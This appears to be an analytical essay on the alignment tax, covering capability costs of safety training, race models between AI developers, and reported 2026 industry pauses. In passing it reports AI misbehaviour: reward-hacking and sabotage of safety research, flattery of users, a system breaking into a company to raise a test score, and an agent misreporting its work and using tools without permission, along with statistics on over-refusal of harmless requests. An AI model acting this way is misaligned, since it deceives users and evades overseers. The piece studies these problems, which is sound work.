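In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured the alignment tax across a range of model sizes. They put 14 sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before each task instead of using RLHF. On two tests of Python programming, small models did worse with this prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse.

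Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar pattern with RLHF. After training, small models had lower average scores across seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The two largest models improved without examples in the prompt and stayed about level with them. Large models that Anthropic had already trained on code also became better at programming, although the human feedback contained hardly any code.

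One possible reason is that larger models forget less when they learn something new. Bai and colleagues also pointed out that people had given feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited large models better. The tax shrank with scale and then became negative, so a researcher who had tested only small models would have wrongly expected alignment training to make large models less capable.

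### The safety tax on reasoning models

The result did not carry over automatically to the reasoning models of 2025. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons at length before answering, to imitate 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They tried two sets of examples, one with a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal and one with long reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which it gave a harmful answer.

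| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Ten minutes of training on the short refusals, using eight chips, made the model almost harmless, but it lost more ability than it had gained from learning to reason. However, the experiment used imitation rather than RLHF, and it did not mix in any reasoning problems. Mixing them in is roughly the remedy OpenAI had used in 2022. The experiment is good evidence that careless safety training can ruin a reasoning model, but weaker evidence of how much capability a leading developer has to give up.

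Another of Huang and colleagues' results hinted at a cause. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on the science test after training on the long refusals, which a related DeepSeek model had written, but it also became only slightly safer, with harmful answers falling from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by having a model reword its safety examples before training on them. The smaller s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning tests before this training. Training on the original short refusals cut that to 18.5 percent, while training on the reworded versions cut it to 48.7, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Both raised the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 38 percent to over 96. Rewording recovered only a fifth of the loss with another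 set of examples, whose reasoning was based on written safety policies.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained on safety and reasoning problems together and changed the training step itself. Let *s* be the change to the model's weights that safety training asks for, and *r* the change that reasoning training asks for. If the two conflict, so that *s* · *r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with

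*s* − (*s* · *r* / |*r*|²) *r*

Suppose safety training would change two weights by +3 and −1, and reasoning training would change only the second, by +2. The two changes to the second weight have opposite signs, so the method drops the −1 and keeps the +3.

Sun and colleagues reported that this effectively eliminated the tax on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee is narrower, since it holds only approximately, for small steps, and for the kinds of reasoning in the training mix. They also define the tax as a fall below the original model's score, so extra reasoning training could hide a loss caused by the safety training. A fairer baseline would be the same model given the same reasoning training without the safety training.

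In other recent measurements, the loss in performance depended heavily on the task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tested direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Over eight training runs, the average loss was 0.55 points for extracting information, which was too small to detect, and 3.5 points for writing JSON, a structured data format. On a third task, labelled "router", it was 30 points.

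Adding alignment data earlier, during pretraining, lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Some of that drop may come from changing the original data mix, which other researchers had tuned for several of the same benchmarks, rather than from alignment itself.

### OpenAI's test of beneficial traits

The most favourable recent result comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data with invented conversations about difficult situations in fields such as health, law and business. They rewarded the model for 15 traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They trained a second model with the same amount of computing power but only standard data.

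The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and benefit to users, by an average of 9 percentage points across all 53. It was significantly worse on three. It also matched or beat the standard model on every test of capability:

| Test | Standard training | With beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
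| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% |

Only the science and software gains were large enough to rule out chance. This is stronger evidence of a negative alignment tax than InstructGPT provided, because the baseline model had already had modern training, while InstructGPT was compared with a raw text predictor. The result doesn't explain why conversations about honesty would improve programming, and the comparison leaves out the work of designing the traits and the data.

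### Refusing harmless requests

A model trained to avoid harm may also refuse safe requests, a drawback that users notice quickly but that mathematics and coding benchmarks don't measure. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard safety instructions, fully refused 38 percent of them.

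Bai and colleagues had seen why this happens. A model can score well on harmlessness by saying "I can't answer that" to every suspicious request, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. Their data made the problem worse because contractors who were trying to provoke the model had picked the more harmful of two answers. The data therefore taught the model what to avoid but included no excellent replies to harmful requests. Anthropic partly fixed this by using more prompts that called for a helpful answer.

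The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was also smaller in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training reward models, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion.

The problem remained in 2026. In the OpenAI experiment, refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not report how many of those refusals were mistakes. The extra refusals do not explain the better safety scores, because on questions that both models answered, the model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

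### Why developers adopted it

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its customers in January 2022 and used almost the same method for ChatGPT that November. Other leading developers soon trained their chatbots in similar ways.

RLHF was easy to adopt because developers could add it as an extra stage to a model they already had. InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and runs on the same chips at the same speed. Developers could try RLHF, measure the result within weeks and return to the original model if it failed. OpenAI's sparse models, by comparison, need at least 100 times the compute of ordinary ones.

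People could also see the difference immediately. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question by writing more questions, while InstructGPT usually answered it. A customer with no interest in safety would still have chosen InstructGPT. Bai and colleagues saw "little reason" to deploy a model without alignment training.

### Flattery and hidden misbehaviour

This history is one reason not to count RLHF as a success for safety. Developers adopted it because customers liked the results, and people sometimes like answers that are false or unsafe.

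Flattery is the best-known example. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people, and reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. Training amplifies even a small bias of this kind. If people choose the flattering one of two otherwise equal answers 55 percent of the time, an accurate reward model scores it 0.2 points higher. With *β* at 0.02, the model that maximises the formula above multiplies the odds of flattery by *e*^(0.2/0.02), or about 22,000. Real training stops well short of that maximum, but it still makes flattery more likely.

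In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

RLHF can also leave more serious problems in place. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then begun to sabotage safety research. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent, which tests of its conversations alone would have missed.

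One reply is that the motive for adoption doesn't matter. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, an essay from the company AE Studio, compares alignment with solar power, which spread because it became cheap, not because buyers cared about the climate. The comparison is only partly convincing. A solar panel cuts emissions whatever its owner's reasons for buying it, but a developer who optimises for what customers like may produce a model that flatters users, as GPT-4o did.

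Another reply is that developers can reward better things than popularity. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests of safety and health, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. The objection is right that training for usefulness does not automatically produce safety, but training aimed at safety can work without making the model less capable, at least on the tests OpenAI ran.

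### Is the tax on alignment negative overall?

AE Studio's essay goes further and argues that "on balance, alignment is not a cost". It lists ten papers in which methods related to alignment improved performance, but several don't support such a broad conclusion. In one, a model generates, combines and refines many answers to a planning problem, which most researchers would call ordinary capabilities work. Another averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF to recover lost skills, which reduces the loss from RLHF but doesn't show a net gain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this averaging as the best of several remedies for losses in translation, reading and question answering, but adds that a slight loss remains.

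The effect on usefulness also depends on which part of alignment the training targets. Training a model to understand and follow instructions clearly makes it more useful. Training it to refuse some customers' requests makes it slightly less useful, because it wrongly refuses others, even when its benchmark scores hold steady. There is little evidence on whether training to prevent hidden misbehaviour makes models more or less useful. OpenAI's experiment included tests of deception and scheming, but a model that behaves well on such tests may still behave differently elsewhere, as Anthropic's saboteur model did.

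A good test of the overall claim would compare a fully aligned model with one that the same developer trained on the same budget purely to please customers and complete tasks. Most published comparisons use a weaker baseline, such as a raw text predictor or a reasoning model without safety training. OpenAI's comparison comes closest, but its standard training may already have included some safety work.

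The essay concedes that methods like these are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models may find new ways around human oversight. In the comments, one reader asked whether governments could tell real alignment research from capabilities work that companies had relabelled to win subsidies. Another thought the argument depended on having enough time to develop better methods before dangerous systems arrive. The reply was that nobody knows how much time there is, so improving alignment faster is worth trying. The second commenter agreed, but only if alignment research doesn't affect when those systems arrive. Research with a negative alignment tax makes AI more capable, so it could make them arrive sooner.

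## How competition decides whether a safety cost is paid

Developers adopted alignment training because customers preferred the result, so a company that skipped it would mostly have hurt its own business. But when a safety measure delays a product or makes it worse, a company that skips it can take customers from one that doesn't. Companies never faced this choice with many safer designs, because those designs had already fallen behind for reasons unrelated to safety.

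### Designs that started behind

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued that general methods win in the long run because they can use more and more computing power. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and programs that rely on search or learning overtake theirs. Chess was one of Sutton's examples. Many researchers had wanted to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 won mainly by searching huge numbers of positions.

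Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that luck plays a larger role. An idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if a different idea would have done better on different machines. Researchers had worked out the main parts of modern neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly. The networks became widely used decades later, when researchers ran them on graphics chips developed for video games.

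Even with as much money from investors as its rival, a safer design might not catch up. If Sutton is right, a design that relies on hand-written knowledge, such as Cyc, would fall further behind each year, because computing power gets cheaper and experts' time doesn't. A model that learns to behave well from human feedback wouldn't have this problem. If Hooker is right, the safer design could catch up, but only if some of the money were spent on suitable chips and software.

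The hardware explanation fits expert systems badly. Many of them ran on computers built for LISP, but companies still gave up on the systems because they were hard to maintain. The explanation fits OpenAI's sparse models better, since today's chips waste most of their computation on the zeros. Sutton's explanation is harder to test because people can decide afterwards which methods count as general. AlphaProof, for instance, learned from huge numbers of attempts but also depended on Lean, which people had built by hand.

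Competing designs rarely get equal investment. Once chips, software and engineers' skills all suit one design, a company has to pay extra to try another.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

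A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6. Both teams know this, and *e* is 0.5.

1. Both teams start with complete safety. A wins by −0.2 to −0.4 and there is no disaster. This outcome is worth 0.5 to B.
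2. B could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. It would then have almost an 80 percent chance of success, which is worth more to it than 0.5.
3. A cuts its own safety to stay ahead, B cuts again, and so on.
4. The cuts stop when A reaches 0.4. B could now win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

A still wins, but now with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

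In general, the winner's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, *e*, capped at 1. If *e* were 1 in this example, the chance of disaster would be 80 percent. If *e* were 0.2 or less, A could take every precaution and B would have no reason to take fewer in order to win. A long lead has the same effect as low enmity.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when nobody has fixed the capabilities in advance. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*. A larger *μ* means that ability matters more and cutting corners matters less. These are the chances of disaster from their formulas, with *e* at 1:

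| *μ* | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. A team's risk-taking matters only if it wins, and with five teams each wins a fifth of the time, so each has less reason to be careful than it would with fewer teams.

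The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is large. Then only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. When teams know everyone's capabilities, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams might sometimes do better to keep their progress secret, although secrecy makes it harder to build trust. When enmity and *μ* are low, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capabilities.

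A newer model gives a contrasting result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace, probably because neither can tell whether the other is doing so. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once and have no agreement to monitor.

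*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people become reckless when they fall behind. Anonymous pairs played rival companies for an average of ten rounds. In each round they chose safe or unsafe development, and the player who had made more progress at the end won. Falling behind led players to develop unsafely. The game left out the customers, regulators and reputation that real executives also have to consider.

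The 2013 model assumes that the winner takes everything and the runner-up has nothing to sell. It also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking and can always go faster by taking more. The assumption that more risk always brings more speed fails for alignment training, which made the product better.

### When developers spend the safety gain on performance

In the race model, the risk always falls when safety requires giving up less capability. Halving the capability a team must give up for complete safety has the same effect as doubling *μ*. For two fully informed teams with *e* at 1, raising *μ* from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 42 to 23 percent, because skimping on safety then gives a team less of an advantage.

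Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, questioned whether safety breakthroughs always make AI systems safer. Their model starts with a curve that shows the best performance a developer can get at each level of safety. After a breakthrough, the same performance carries less risk. The developer can then keep the same performance and be safer, or build a more powerful system and face about as much risk as before. Modeling Cooperation, the research group that built the web app, compares safety breakthroughs to seat belts, whose benefit shrinks if drivers respond by taking more risks.

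Suppose each unit of performance adds 2 percentage points to the risk of disaster, and a fairly cautious developer stops at 10 units, with a risk of 20 percent. A breakthrough then halves the risk per unit. If the developer stays at 10 units, its risk falls to 10 percent. If competition pushes it to 20 units, its risk is 20 percent, the same as before the breakthrough.

Now suppose that going beyond 12 units is prohibitively expensive. The cautious developer's risk then falls from 20 percent to at most 12 percent. A reckless developer was already at 12 units before the breakthrough, so its risk halves from 24 to 12 percent. A small improvement in safety therefore reduces risk most among developers who care least about it, because they are already at the performance limit. A very large improvement helps with both kinds. If the breakthrough cut the risk per unit by 90 percent, neither developer's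 risk could exceed 2.4 percent.

Developers may take more risk after a safety breakthrough even without competition, though competition often makes the effect stronger. The effect is also more likely when developers don't bear all the harm they might cause, or when there is no regulation. The added risk usually cancels only part of the safety gain. The model can produce cases where a breakthrough leaves everyone in more danger, but Modeling Cooperation considers these highly unlikely in practice. They arise only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins.

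In the model, safety research doesn't raise the limit on performance. Human feedback arguably did raise it for GPT-3, by making the system far more useful to customers. If a safety method raises the limit, developers will use some of the gain to improve performance, even if they were already building the most powerful system they could.

### Promises that depended on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote policies on when they would hold back a dangerous model, and both later made those policies depend more on what other companies do. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its safety framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

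In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In explaining the change, the company discussed what happens if one developer pauses to add safety measures while others continue.

This resembles team A's reasoning in the race model, where A cuts its precautions only because B might. The argument is respectable, since a pause by one careful company could let a careless one take the lead. But a company that reserves the right to relax its rules when a rival does gives that rival less reason to keep its own.

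OpenAI's clause only gave it permission, however. When one of its models approached the framework's highest risk level in 2026, the company slowed down.

### The pause in August 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development. Leo Gao, who worked on the company's sparse models, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". He compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both would do better if they cooperated.

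OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, without waiting for other companies to do the same, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement. OpenAI had early evidence that a new model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking abilities, and its framework committed it to pausing development at that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. The written commitment therefore seems to have influenced the decision, though the break-in had also given the company an urgent reason to stop.

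OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its research, including the written reasoning and internal activity of its models. It estimated that this takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, and Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down itself. OpenAI was therefore taking on an expense that at least one major rival had declined to share, which the simple race model would not predict.

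### The shelved release

On September 28 OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

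The persistence that makes an agent useful can also lead it to bypass restrictions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's latest model "didn't quite meet the bar", and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a need to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI's decision not to release the model is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a release after alignment tests. It is weaker evidence that developers will accept a loss when only outsiders benefit. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work, so releasing the model could have lost OpenAI business as well as endangered other people.

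The race model also exaggerates what a company loses by waiting, because its winner takes everything. In 2026, a developer that missed one release could still sell the next. The model may fit better if one company gets close to an AI that could give it a permanent lead.

### Paying in time and paying in capability

OpenAI's main sacrifice for safety was time. *AI #195* (November 2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, covers that month's release of GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model OpenAI had shelved. Customers therefore got a newer model within about seven weeks of the shelved model's earliest planned release date. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

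The running cost of monitoring can also be expressed as a delay. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, having to monitor everything at 20 percent extra would set a company back about five weeks. Monitoring half its work would set it back just under three. Each delay stays constant if the percentage does. Both are at least as long as the delay implied by the 10 percent tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive, which suggests Leike was too pessimistic about at least one company in one year.

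| Cost | Form | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | Delay | OpenAI paid it |
| Monitoring at about 20% extra compute | Running cost | OpenAI paid it |
| Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra | Delay | OpenAI paid it and released a successor |
| Rewarding readable reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 | Slight loss of performance | DeepSeek paid it, because users preferred the result |
| Selling only AI that takes no actions | Lasting loss of an ability | Leading developers refused |

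Extra time can improve a model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model it had slowed in August, was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, although its reasoning was harder to monitor.

A lasting limit on capability is much harder for one company to accept. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) called for shared standards that limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's reasoning that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. The limits could move as confidence in safety grew, and OpenAI had not yet specified the first limit or the test for going beyond it.

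An agreement would remove only part of the incentive to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides that incentive into three parts: a preference for earlier rewards, harm that falls on others, and the contest between developers. Even a developer with no rivals would want its profits sooner and might ignore some of the danger to everyone else.

Companies would also need a way to check that their rivals were complying. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of publicly saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.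 Voluntary reports are useful, but they would give competitors little reason to trust that OpenAI had stopped at an agreed limit.
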